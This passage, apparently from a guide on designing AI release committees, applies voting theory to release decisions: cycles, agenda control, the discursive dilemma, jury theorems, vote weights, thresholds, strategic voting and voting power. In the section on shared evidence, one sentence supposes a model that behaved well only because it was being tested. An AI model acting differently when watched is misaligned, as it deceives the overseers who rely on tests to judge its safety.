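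Such cycles are probably uncommon on a real committee. Miller reports that if voters choose their rankings at random, three voters and three options produce a cycle about 5.6% of the time. With three options, the figure is about 8% for 11 voters and never goes above 8.8%, however many voters there are. It rises much faster with the number of options, and with 11 options and a very large electorate, there is no Condorcet winner about half the time. Random rankings are close to a worst case, and researchers have found very few clear examples of cycles in practice.

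Cycles are also likely to be rare in release decisions because release, restricted release and hold lie on a scale from least to most cautious. The economist Duncan Black showed that there can be no cycle if each member prefers options nearer their own favourite to those further off in the same direction. With an odd number of members, the median member's favourite then wins. The original nine members meet this condition, and the fifth most cautious of them favours restricted release. The condition fails if any member ranks restricted release below both release and hold.

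A cycle may have occurred in the US Congress in the 1950s. Representative Adam Clayton Powell repeatedly proposed amending bills for federal aid to education so that racially segregated schools would get none. Northern Democrats ranked the amended bill first, the original second and no bill last. Southern Democrats ranked the original first, no bill second and the amended bill last. Republicans ranked no bill first, the amended bill second and the original last. No bloc had a majority. The amendment passed with Republican votes, then Republicans and Southern Democrats defeated the amended bill.

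The three groups on the committee have these preferences if the original bill is a restricted release, the amendment lifts the restrictions, and the default outcome is a hold. The committee lifts the restrictions by 6–3 and then rejects the full release by 6–3. The three members who most wanted a full release end up with a hold, their last choice. They would have done better to vote against lifting the restrictions, because a restricted release would have beaten a hold in the final vote.

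Some people suspect that the Republicans liked Powell's amendment less than they claimed and supported it only to kill the bill. A member who wants to hold a model back could do the same by voting to loosen a release proposal until it can't pass. Other members can defend against this by anticipating the final vote, which requires knowing roughly how their colleagues will vote.

The chair has more control if the committee takes each option as a separate yes-or-no question and stops at the first that gets a majority. Miller notes that many continental European parliaments vote this way. With the original nine members and hold as the default, release fails 4–5 if the chair puts it first, and restricted release then passes 6–3. If the chair puts restricted release first, and members vote yes only for their favourite among the options left, it gets two votes. Release then fails 4–5, and the company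 holds the model. A chair who wants a hold would put restricted release first. The six members who prefer restricted release to a hold could still pass it on that first vote, but only if the four who want a full release realise that they can't get it.

A charter can remove most of this control by requiring a vote on every pair of options and making the default outcome the result if the votes form a cycle. It should also specify who can add options and when the list closes, since a late addition can affect the result as much as the order of votes can.

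### Voting on the criteria or on the release

A safety framework may require a model to meet several criteria before release. Suppose there are two: the company has tested the model adequately, and the model's safeguards are adequate. The three members of a committee judge them as follows.

| Member | Tests adequate? | Safeguards adequate? | Release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
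| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2–1) | Yes (2–1) | No (1–2) |

The company releases the model if the committee votes on the criteria and the company applies the framework to the results, but holds it if the committee votes on the release itself. Each member is consistent, but the three majorities together contradict the framework, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges, where one majority may find that a contract was valid and another that the defendant's behaviour breached it, although most of the judges would find the defendant not liable.

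More criteria can make the conflict worse. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should buy it if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so each condition passes 2–1 while all three employees oppose the purchase. A safety committee with three criteria could likewise approve a release that none of its members supports.

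When a release must meet every criterion, voting on each criterion separately can approve releases that a direct vote would reject, but it can't block a release that a direct vote would approve. This assumes that both procedures use the same threshold and that members vote consistently. If a majority votes for release, the same people also vote yes on each criterion, so every criterion passes. A company is therefore wrong to present voting on the criteria as stricter, whether or not it is more rigorous.

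The same is true if the framework lists several reasons to stop and any one of them is enough. Suppose the company must hold a model if it is dangerous in biology or in cybersecurity. One member sees neither danger, one sees only the biology danger, and one sees only the cybersecurity danger. Two of the three want to hold the model, but if they vote on each danger separately, each gets only one of the three votes and the company releases the model.

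### Why a better formula doesn't solve the dilemma

One might hope that some other way of counting would avoid the problem. List and Pettit proved that none can do so without giving up something else. Their theorem covers a group of at least two people who judge two unconnected propositions, the proposition that both are true, and the denial that both are true. Each person's judgments are complete (they accept each proposition or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (they accept whatever follows from what they already accept). No procedure can always give the group judgments that are equally rational and also meet three conditions:

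- Universal domain: the procedure works for any combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

The committee of three shows why. Two members believe that the tests are adequate, two that the safeguards are adequate, and two that they are not both adequate. Under anonymity and systematicity, propositions with the same number of supporters must get the same verdict, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept that both are adequate, and therefore that the tests are adequate, which it has just rejected. This argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so a different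 threshold doesn't help.

A group can avoid the contradiction by dropping one of the conditions, and a charter could include a clause for each option. If the group drops anonymity, a chair or another named person settles the conflict. If it drops systematicity, the committee votes on some propositions and derives the rest, as it does when it votes on the criteria. If the committee votes only on the release, it avoids the contradiction by having no official view on the criteria.

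Another escape is to give up completeness and accept only propositions with very broad support. With $k$ propositions, counting each one and its negation as one, the group's judgments are consistent if accepting any proposition requires the votes of more than $(k-1)/k$ of the members. For tests, safeguards and release, $k$ is 3, so a committee of nine would need seven votes for any verdict. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so at least one member accepts all of them, and that member's views are consistent. But the committee may reach no verdict on some questions, and then the default outcome applies.

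Finally, universal domain may be more than a particular committee needs. The dilemma can't arise if an odd number of members can line up so that, on every proposition, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no, because the majority then always agrees with the middle member. This happens when members differ only in strictness, with the stricter ones rejecting every criterion that the more lenient ones reject and perhaps others too. It fails when members worry about different things, so a committee with one specialist in testing and another in security is more exposed to the dilemma than one whose members differ only in how cautious they are, although there are good reasons to want both specialists.

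If the questions are logically unrelated, separate majority votes cannot contradict each other, but they can still leave most members on the losing side of most questions. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) study this result, known as Anscombe's paradox, in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*.

### Which vote is more often correct

The best argument for voting on criteria is that it puts the committee's reasons on record. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, discuss the view that people should be able to contest a decision by questioning the reasons for it. If the committee votes only on whether to release a model, an outsider can't tell whether it thought the safeguards were adequate. With a separate vote on safeguards, people can trace a later failure to a specific judgment. A committee may also vote on tests in March and safeguards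 in June, and those votes then limit what it can consistently decide about the release.

One reason to vote on the release itself is that members are responsible for what the company does, and a majority may reasonably object to a release it opposed. Members may also disagree about what counts as a criterion. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise can be another's conclusion. A member may be surer that a model is unsafe overall than of which safeguard will fail. Voting on criteria also encourages tactical voting. In the committee of three, member B thinks the tests are adequate but opposes release. By voting no on the tests, B can make that criterion fail 1–2 and so block the release.

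Bovens and Rabinowicz ask which procedure is more often correct, assuming that each criterion really is or isn't met. In their model, each member judges each criterion correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others and of their own other judgments. Each criterion is met with probability $q$, also independently. With three members, a majority is right about a single criterion with probability

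$$M = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

If both criteria are met, the vote on criteria gives the right decision with probability $M^2$, because both majorities must be right. If only one is met, the probability is $1 - M(1-M)$, since the decision is wrong only when the committee is right about the criterion that is met and wrong about the other. If neither is met, it is $1-(1-M)^2$. For the vote on release, the same three expressions with $p$ in place of $M$ give the chance that one member votes correctly. Putting that chance into the formula for a majority of three gives the chance that the committee decides correctly.

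The table applies these formulas to a committee of three. The last column shows how often a company would be right if it had no committee and never released anything.

| Each member's accuracy ($p$) | Chance that each criterion is met ($q$) | Vote on criteria | Vote on release | Always hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 20% | 82.5% | 88.1% | 96% |
| 60% | 50% | 71.0% | 73.4% | 75% |
| 60% | 80% | 55.1% | 50.0% | 36% |
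| 80% | 20% | 95.5% | 96.3% | 96% |
| 80% | 50% | 90.1% | 89.1% | 75% |
| 80% | 80% | 84.4% | 78.9% | 36% |

Bovens and Rabinowicz find that voting on the criteria is usually more accurate, but that voting on the conclusion tends to do better when the committee is small, its members are not very competent, and the criteria are rarely met. A safety committee might well fit that description, since it has few members and faces questions that nobody can answer reliably.

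But the last column weakens this argument for voting on the release. In both rows with 60% accuracy where voting on the release does better, always holding the model does better still. Voting on the release has the advantage there because the committee rejects more models, not because it judges them more accurately. When both criteria are met, a committee with 60% accuracy approves the release 42% of the time if it votes on the criteria and 30% if it votes on the release. When only one is met, it wrongly approves the release about 23% of the time if it votes on the criteria and 15% if it votes on the release. The better procedure therefore depends on how much worse a bad release is than an unnecessary hold, and the percentages in the table count them equally.

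The result is much clearer if the committee must also be right for the right reasons. By this standard, voting on the criteria always does at least as well as voting on the release. A vote on the release succeeds only if a majority of members are each right about both criteria, while a vote on the criteria can succeed with a different majority for each. With three members at 60% accuracy, voting on the criteria succeeds 42% of the time and voting on the release 30%. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) extend the model and conclude that, under constraints they consider reasonable, voting on the criteria does better by this standard than any other procedure, although it isn't always easy to carry out.

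Two economics papers also favour voting on premises. *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) proves that it makes better use of members' information in a group of any finite size, if the members are rational and want the same thing. This seems to conflict with the table, but Bovens and Rabinowicz's model assumes that members just report what they believe, whereas rational members could adjust their votes to the rule. *The discursive dilemma in monetary policy* (Claussen and Røisland, 2010) finds that voting on premises tends to produce better interest-rate decisions when board members disagree about the parameters of their economic model. Neither result covers a committee whose members want different things.

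A committee can get most of the benefit of both procedures by voting on each criterion, publishing or at least recording the results, and then requiring a separate majority for the release. The outcome is the same as if it had voted only on the release, because any release with a majority also passes the criteria. But the committee also has a record of its reasons, and if the criteria pass and the release fails, the members know they need to explain the difference. This arrangement suits a company that would rather hold back a safe model than release a dangerous one, unless the company has promised to apply its published criteria mechanically.

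### Panels or the full board

A large board may divide into panels to save time or use its members' expertise. Suppose nine members form three panels of three, all panels vote on the same release, and the company follows the majority of panels. Four members are enough to release the model if two sit on one panel and two on another:

| Panel | For release | Against release | Panel's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
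| First | 2 | 1 | Release |
| Second | 2 | 1 | Release |
| Third | 0 | 3 | Hold |
| All nine members | 4 | 5 | Release, by two panels to one |

This is a majority inversion, in which a majority of panels decides against a majority of the individual members. It happens because each panel passes on only its decision, so a 2–1 vote counts as much as a 3–0 vote. Miller's real examples include the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2016 and the British general election of 1951.

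To find out how often it happens, suppose that all nine members vote by flipping coins. There are $2^9 = 512$ equally likely results. Release can win two panels with no more than four votes only if it gets exactly two votes in each of those panels and none in the third. There are three ways to choose the panel that it loses, and three ways to choose the dissenter in each panel that it wins, which makes $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ results. Another 27 results have hold winning against a majority for release. The probability is therefore

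$$\frac{54}{512} \approx 10.5\%.$$

All 54 inversions occur when the members split 5–4, which makes up about 21% of the 252 results with that split. The figure also holds when votes aren't coin flips. If five board members oppose a release, four support it, and the company assigns them to panels at random, the four win about 21% of the time. If someone who knows their views assigns them deliberately, the four can win every time. Random assignment, or fixed panels that the company cannot change before a particular vote, prevents this manipulation.

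Inversions become more frequent in larger bodies if everybody still flips coins. The next table extends the same calculation.

| Structure | Fewest members who can win | Probability of an inversion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 panels of 3 | 4 of 9 | 10.5% |
| 3 panels of 5 | 6 of 15 | 12.8% |
| 5 panels of 3 | 6 of 15 | 13.2% |
| 5 panels of 5 | 9 of 25 | 15.3% |
| 3 very large panels | Just over a third | 16.2% |
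| Very many very large panels | Just over a quarter | 20.6% |

The coin-flip baseline exaggerates the problem for most questions, because it makes large groups split almost evenly every time. If each of the nine members independently supports release with probability $s$, the probability of an inversion is $27[s(1-s)]^4$. That is 10.5% when $s$ is 0.5, 5.3% when it is 0.7, and 1.8% when it is 0.8. So panels do little harm on questions where most members agree.

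Published studies mostly concern elections, and their estimates depend on how the researchers assume opinion is distributed. *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election* (Feix, Lepelley and colleagues, 2002) compares four probability models for districts with equal populations. *The probability of majority inversion in a two-stage voting system* (2018) considers three states in which a candidate's share of the vote is equally likely to take any value. If the states are equal in size and have one vote each, the probability of an inversion is exactly 12.5%. This is lower than the 16.2% for coin flips because the paper's assumption allows for landslides. The paper also proves that inversions become more likely as the states become more unequal in size, as long as none has more than half of the votes in the second stage.

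Unequal panels have a similar effect on a small board. If the nine members form panels of five, three and one, with one vote per panel, coin flips produce an inversion in 58 of the 512 cases, only slightly more than before. But three members can win against six if they hold two seats on the panel of three and the only seat on the panel of one. A drafter who gives a specialist their own panel should probably not also give that panel a full vote.

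These figures apply when every panel votes on the same question and the majority of panels decides the outcome. They don't cover separate chambers that must all agree, or a single panel that drafts a decision for the full board, as at Meta's Oversight Board.

A company that wants panels for their expertise can have them investigate separately and report to the full board, which then votes. If the members can't all meet, each panel can report its vote count instead of its decision, and the company can add the counts. If two panels vote 2–1 for release and a third votes 3–0 against, the total is 4 for and 5 against, so the company holds the model back.

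## Setting thresholds and weights for correct decisions

Bovens and Rabinowicz compared voting on criteria with voting on a release by asking which is more often correct. A drafter can choose thresholds and weights in the same way, by asking which ones would make the committee most often correct about whether a system is safe.

Setting thresholds and weights for correct decisions only makes sense if the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. "Is this model safe enough?" is partly about how much risk is acceptable, and members can disagree about that even if they expect the same harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that an ambiguous question has an ambiguous standard of correctness. It would be better for a charter to have members vote on a question that events could settle, such as whether the model would enable a serious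 cyberattack within a year. The threshold can then reflect how much risk the company accepts.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet, the philosopher after whom the Condorcet winner is named, published the basic result in 1785. A group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Each member is right with the same probability $p$, which is greater than one half, and members' chances of being right are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem says that the probability of a correct majority then rises with the (odd) number of members $n$, and approaches certainty as $n$ grows. That probability is

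$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time, a majority of five 83.7%, and a majority of nine 90.1%. At 60% accuracy, a majority of nine is right only 73.3% of the time. If members are wrong more often than right, a bigger committee does worse. At 40% accuracy, a majority of nine is right 26.7% of the time.

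The theorem doesn't support adding members who are less accurate than the existing ones. A committee of three members who each have 80% accuracy is right 89.6% of the time, but adding two members with 60% accuracy lowers this to 86.9%. The new members might still be worth having if they notice things the others miss, because the members' errors would then be less likely to coincide.

### Weights for members of unequal accuracy

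When some members are more accurate than others, equal votes may waste what the best ones know. Assume for now that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, that the two kinds of error are equally bad, and that member $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ in either case. A vote for release from that member is then $p_i/(1-p_i)$ times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. Because the votes are independent, these ratios multiply, and votes against release divide:

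$$\text{odds that the model is safe} = \prod_{i \in \text{for}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \times \prod_{i \in \text{against}} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

The committee should release the model if the odds are greater than 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so this is the same as comparing the total weight on each side, where each member has the weight

$$w_i = \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) sets out the problem for people who have the same aims but differ in ability, such as three department heads running a firm. Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman also published the log-odds rule in 1984. The table applies this rule to three committees, using natural logarithms.

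| Members' accuracy | Log-odds weights | Best member alone | Equal votes | Log-odds weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90%, 70%, 60% | 2.20, 0.85, 0.41 | 90% | 83.4% | 90% |
| 80%, 70%, 70% | 1.39, 0.85, 0.85 | 80% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| 80%, 70%, 70%, 60%, 60% | 1.39, 0.85, 0.85, 0.41, 0.41 | 80% | 81.3% | 83.6% |

On the first committee, all three members are right with probability $0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.378$. The chances that exactly two are right are 0.252, 0.162 and 0.042, depending on who is wrong. A simple majority is therefore right with probability 0.834, which is lower than the best member's 0.9. Under the log-odds rule, that member's weight of 2.20 is more than the other two have together, so the other two are null members, whose votes never change the outcome.

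On the second committee, the two weaker members together outweigh the best one, so any two members can outvote the third, just as they could with equal votes. In general, equal votes are best for an odd number of members if the least accurate majority outweighs everyone else. For a committee of five, this is true whenever all the accuracies lie between 70% and 78%. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the exact conditions.

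The third committee does need unequal weights, but they can be whole numbers. Weights of 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, with five votes needed to win, give the same result as the logarithms in every possible vote. *The essential ranking of decision rules in small panels of experts* finds that only seven weighted majority rules can be best for panels of up to five, if the two options are symmetrical. In whole numbers, they are 1-0-0-0-0, 1-1-1-0-0, 2-1-1-1-0, 1-1-1-1-1, 2-2-1-1-1, 3-1-1-1-1 and 3-2-2-1-1. A drafter therefore doesn't need to measure anyone's accuracy to the nearest percentage point.

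### Thresholds when one error is worse

Releasing a dangerous model usually does more harm than delaying a safe one. Let $R$ be the first harm divided by the second. Releasing a model has lower expected harm than delaying it if the odds that it is safe are greater than $R$.

Take five members with 70% accuracy, and assume again that the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before they vote. Each vote for release multiplies the odds by $0.7/0.3 = 7/3$, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. After $k$ votes for release, the odds are

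$$\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{k-(5-k)} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{2k-5}.$$

Suppose a committee has five members who each judge correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another, and that release and hold are equally likely to be right before the vote. The odds that release is right are then 2.3 to 1 after a 3–2 vote for it, 12.7 to 1 after 4–1, and 69.2 to 1 after 5–0. If a wrong release is ten times as bad as a wrong hold, the committee should require 4–1, because 12.7 is more than 10 and 2.3 is not. If a wrong release is twenty times as bad, it should require 5–0. If it is a hundred times as bad, even a unanimous vote isn't enough, and the company should hold the model until it has better evidence.

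The next table shows what each threshold costs, counting a wrong hold as one unit.

| Votes needed for release | Unsafe models released | Safe models held back | Average cost if $R = 10$ | Average cost if $R = 20$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 16.3% | 16.3% | 0.90 | 1.71 |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 47.2% | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 83.2% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Never release | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

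Unanimity is the best rule at $R = 20$, but it holds back five out of six safe models and is only slightly better than never releasing anything. A company that finds this unacceptable should look for more accurate members or better tests, or admit that it doesn't think a wrong release is twenty times as bad. If the charter lets releases go ahead unless the committee objects, letting any two of the five members stop a release is equivalent to requiring a 4–1 vote.

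A prior belief about safety can matter as much as the harm from a wrong decision. If nine out of ten models that reach the committee are safe, the odds that a model is safe start at 9 to 1, and a 3–2 vote for release raises them to 21 to 1. A bare majority is then enough even when a wrong release is twenty times as harmful as a wrong refusal. *Are qualified majority rules special?* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1984) likewise finds that the best special majority depends on the bias towards the status quo, members' ability and the size of the group. Management can therefore argue for a low threshold by claiming that its models are nearly always safe, so whoever sets the threshold should ask where that claim comes from.

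Committee size matters because the odds that the majority is right depend on the margin in votes, not the percentage. If each member is right 70% of the time and the prior odds are even, a margin of three gives odds of 12.7 to 1, whether the vote is 4–1 or 6–3. A two-thirds rule requires 6–3 on a committee of nine but 14–7 on a committee of 21, where the margin of seven gives odds of about 377 to 1. So if a charter sets a percentage and the committee grows, the standard of evidence rises without anyone deciding to raise it.

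A drafter can account for both unequal weights and unequal harms from wrong decisions by requiring the total weight for release to exceed the total weight against by more than $\log R$. On the committee with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60%, the best member no longer decides alone if $R = 10$. Release requires votes from both of the first two members, and the third member's vote still never changes the outcome.

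### Members who share their evidence

These calculations assume that members make mistakes independently, but members of a safety committee often read the same test results, written by the same staff. If a model behaved well only because it was being tested, all the members may be misled at once. Secret ballots stop members from copying one another's votes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that shared evidence, concepts and methods still make votes correlated.

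Suppose the evidence is helpful in five cases out of six, and each member is right 80% of the time in those cases. In the sixth case it is misleading, and each member is right only 20% of the time. Each member is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is now right 79.5% of the time instead of 83.7%. Adding members cannot raise this above 83.3%, because a very large committee is right when the evidence is helpful and wrong when it is misleading.

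Correlation weakens unanimity much more. If the evidence is equally likely to mislead about safe and unsafe models, the odds after a 5–0 vote fall from 69:1 to about 5:1, and they never exceed 5:1 however many members agree. So if a wrong release is ten times as bad as a wrong hold, and the prior odds are even, no vote of any size justifies a release. More independent evidence can make up for a bad test that everybody relies on, but a stricter threshold can't. For example, an outside laboratory could design and run its own tests and report directly to some of the members.

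The best weights also change when members' votes depend on each other. On the committee with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70%, suppose the last two always vote alike because they rely on the same adviser. With equal votes, the pair decides everything, and the committee is right 70% of the time. The pair contributes only one opinion, so it is better to let the first member decide, with 80% accuracy. Nitzan and Paroush, in *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, study such dependence and identify the best rule for the special case of total interdependence. For partial dependence, the drafter would have to know how often members make the same mistakes, which is even harder to find out than how often each is wrong.

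### Estimating accuracy from a short record

A few past decisions give only a rough estimate of a member's accuracy. Someone who was right in eight cases out of ten has an estimated accuracy of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%, so the log-odds weight could be anything from slightly below zero to 3.7. A member who was right ten times out of ten would get an infinite weight if the drafter put the raw record into the formula.

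Rare harms make the problem worse. If one model in 50 is dangerous, a member who always votes for release is right 98% of the time. The formula gives that member a weight of 3.9, more than four times the weight of someone with 70% accuracy, although the vote carries no information. To avoid this mistake, the company needs to know separately how often each member approves safe models and how often they reject dangerous ones. But there is about an 82% chance that ten decisions will include no dangerous model. And when the committee holds a model back, the company may never learn whether it was dangerous.

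A company could test members on constructed cases with known answers. This would at least expose someone who approves everything, though performance on constructed cases may not carry over to a new kind of danger.

Weighting votes also leads to arguments over who counts as an expert. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some citizens judge better than others. He rejects rule by the competent because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could reasonably object. His argument has less force for a company committee, because nobody has a general right to sit on one, and the company already chooses members for their expertise, which in effect gives everyone else a weight of zero.

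Getting the weights wrong is a more worrying risk in practice. In the earlier committee, whose members have accuracies of 80%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 60%, the right weights raise the committee's accuracy from 81.3% to 83.6%. But if the company confuses the best member with one of the worst and gives three votes to the wrong one, accuracy falls to 75.2%. The possible loss is more than twice the gain, so the company should use these weights only if it is more than 72% sure which of the two is better. If all the members seem reasonably competent, the committee should probably keep equal votes, and the company should put its effort into choosing good members.

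### Strategic voting under unanimity

The calculations so far also assume that members vote for what they privately believe. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why this assumption may fail when a jury must be unanimous to convict. The same reasoning applies to a committee that must be unanimous to release a model.

When release requires a unanimous vote, the vote of a member who privately thinks a model is unsafe changes the result only if everyone else votes for release. If four colleagues who are each right 70% of the time vote for release according to their own judgment, the odds that the model is safe are 12.7 to 1, even after counting this member's doubt. A member who considers releasing an unsafe model and blocking a safe one equally bad should therefore vote for release. But every member can reason this way, and if doubters often vote for release, a colleague's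 vote for release is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer look for an equilibrium, in which no member would gain by voting differently. In their equilibrium for a committee of five, members who think the model is safe vote for release, and those who doubt it vote for release 58% of the time. This assumes that each member is right 70% of the time, that the model is beforehand as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that the two possible errors are equally bad. At the 58% rate, doubters are indifferent between the two votes. The same calculation for other committee sizes gives the following error rates.

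| Members | Either error, honest simple majority | Unsafe models released, strategic unanimity | Safe models held back, strategic unanimity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 21.6% | 14.1% | 49.9% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| 9 | 9.9% | 20.0% | 48.0% |

With five or nine members, unanimity produces more of both errors than simple majority does. The share of unsafe models released also rises with the size of the committee, which supports Feddersen and Pesendorfer's claim that under unanimity a bigger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

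However, the result depends on a mismatch between the threshold and the members' view of the costs. If members believe that a wrong release is ten times as costly, doubters on the committee of five vote for release only about 3% of the time. If they believe it is twenty times as costly, they always vote honestly, because odds of 12.7 to 1 are too low for them, and unanimity is also the best threshold. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks proved the general point in 1996 that a finite committee makes full use of its members' information only under the rule that makes honest voting an equilibrium. Strategic voting is therefore a strong objection to unanimity if members mainly want to be right, but a weak one if they are already very cautious.

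A second reply is to change what happens after a split vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) adds the possibility of a mistrial, after which another jury may hear the case. It identifies general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium, and shows that unanimity then performs better than any other rule. A safety committee could similarly require unanimity both to release a model and to reject it for good, with more testing if the members disagree. A doubter's vote could then matter whether the others all want to release the model or all want to reject it, so the doubter would have less reason to set the doubt aside.

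### Experiments on unanimity and discussion

People vote strategically in laboratory experiments. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) put subjects into groups of three or six and gave each subject private information about the correct verdict. They varied whether conviction needed a majority or unanimity, and whether the group could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted to convict even though their own information pointed to innocence. The theory of strategic voting predicted individual votes well but group decisions less well.

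*Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (Li and Suzuki, 2015) reports that subjects voted strategically even when the experiment stated no probabilities. Experimenters usually tell subjects exactly how reliable their information is, but a safety committee has no such figure, so this result suggests that strategic voting may also occur outside the laboratory.

Discussion seems to remove most of the difference between the rules. If members want the same thing and share their views honestly before the vote, each can work out what the combined evidence supports, and all will vote the same way under any threshold. *A rationale for unanimity in committees* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2017) reviews two sets of experiments, one by Guarnaschelli and colleagues and the other by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv. In both, a straw poll or a chat before the vote largely eliminated the advantage of majority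 rule. In Goeree and Yariv's experiments, subjects mostly told the truth even when they had reasons to want different outcomes.

It is less clear that unanimity encourages discussion. In Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), Feddersen said that it doesn't seem to do so as well as some people had thought. In a later model by Chan and colleagues, unanimity lets the more patient members keep a discussion going, which gives some support to the view that it encourages discussion.

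Discussion also makes members' judgments less independent, so a 5–0 vote afterwards isn't five separate pieces of evidence, since all five members may have accepted the same argument. A committee can have members write down their judgments before the meeting, then discuss them and vote. The written judgments show how much independent support the release had, and the discussion lets members correct mistakes that a count alone wouldn't reveal.

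Breitmoser and Valasek's experiment is the best evidence for unanimity. They consider members who gain or lose something from their own vote, whatever the committee decides. For example, someone on a drug approval committee may want to avoid blame for approving a drug that later proves harmful. Under majority rule, such a member can tell colleagues that the evidence favours approval, vote against it, and hope that the others approve the drug. This doesn't work under unanimity, because a single vote against approval blocks it.

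The experiment compared majority and unanimity at two levels of this private reward, with a round of messages before each vote. Under majority rule, the researchers classified 20–26% of subjects as free-riders, who tended to send misleading messages and then vote for the option with the reward. Under unanimity, the researchers estimated that there were no free-riders. Subjects were also more truthful under unanimity, paid more attention to one another's messages, and more often made the best decision.

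To apply this result to a safety committee, a drafter has to know which vote the members find uncomfortable. If they fear blame for approving a dangerous model, the result supports requiring unanimity for release. But employees may be more afraid of annoying management by voting to hold a model back. A secret ballot is a better remedy in that case, since management can't punish a vote it can't see. The result would instead support requiring unanimity for a hold, so that nobody could leave the unpopular vote to colleagues, but that rule would be unsafe because one member could force a release.

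## Measuring the influence that weights give

A member with twice another's weight doesn't necessarily have twice the influence. Suppose three members have weights of 2, 2 and 1. If a proposal needs three of the five votes, any two members can pass it, so the member with one vote has as much influence as each of the others. If it needs four votes, it passes if and only if the first two members both support it. The third is then a null member, despite holding a fifth of the votes.

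From 1958 to 1973, Luxembourg had a vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community but no influence on qualified majority decisions (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025, *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*). France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority took 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because all their weights were even. At a threshold of 11, Luxembourg would have had the same voting power as Belgium or the Netherlands.

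### Counting critical votes

The most common measure of voting power is the Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946 and John Banzhaf developed independently in 1965. Call the members who vote yes a coalition. A member is critical to a winning coalition if it would lose without them. If $\eta_i$ is the number of coalitions to which member $i$ is critical, and there are $n$ members, the index has two versions:

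$$\text{absolute index} = \frac{\eta_i}{2^{n-1}}, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{\eta_i}{\sum_j \eta_j}.$$

The other members can vote in $2^{n-1}$ ways, so the absolute index is the probability that member $i$'s vote changes the result if everybody else votes by flipping a fair coin. The shares compare members with each other and add up to 100%.

In this example, four members, A to D, have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The table lists every coalition with at least 6 votes and shows which members are critical to it at thresholds of 6 and 7.

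| Coalition | Votes | Critical at a threshold of 6 | Critical at a threshold of 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | 7 | A, B | A, B |
| A, C | 6 | A, C | Loses |
| A, B, C | 9 | A | A, B |
| A, B, D | 8 | A, B | A, B |
| A, C, D | 7 | A, C | A, C, D |
| B, C, D | 6 | B, C, D | Loses |
| A, B, C, D | 10 | Nobody | A |

At a threshold of 6, A is critical five times, B and C three times each, and D once, so their shares are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. B has three votes and C has two, but they have equal power because either can win with A, and winning without A requires B, C and D to all agree.

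At a threshold of 7, the shares are 5/10, 3/10, 1/10 and 1/10. C now has only as much power as D, despite having twice the weight. A has gained a veto, because the other three have only six votes between them.

However, A's absolute index is 5/8 at both thresholds. The higher threshold lets A block a proposal that everyone else supports, but A can no longer pass one with only C's help. A's share rises only because C has lost influence. The committee also passes fewer proposals, since five of the 16 possible coalitions win instead of seven. A drafter who looked only at the shares might overestimate A's gain.

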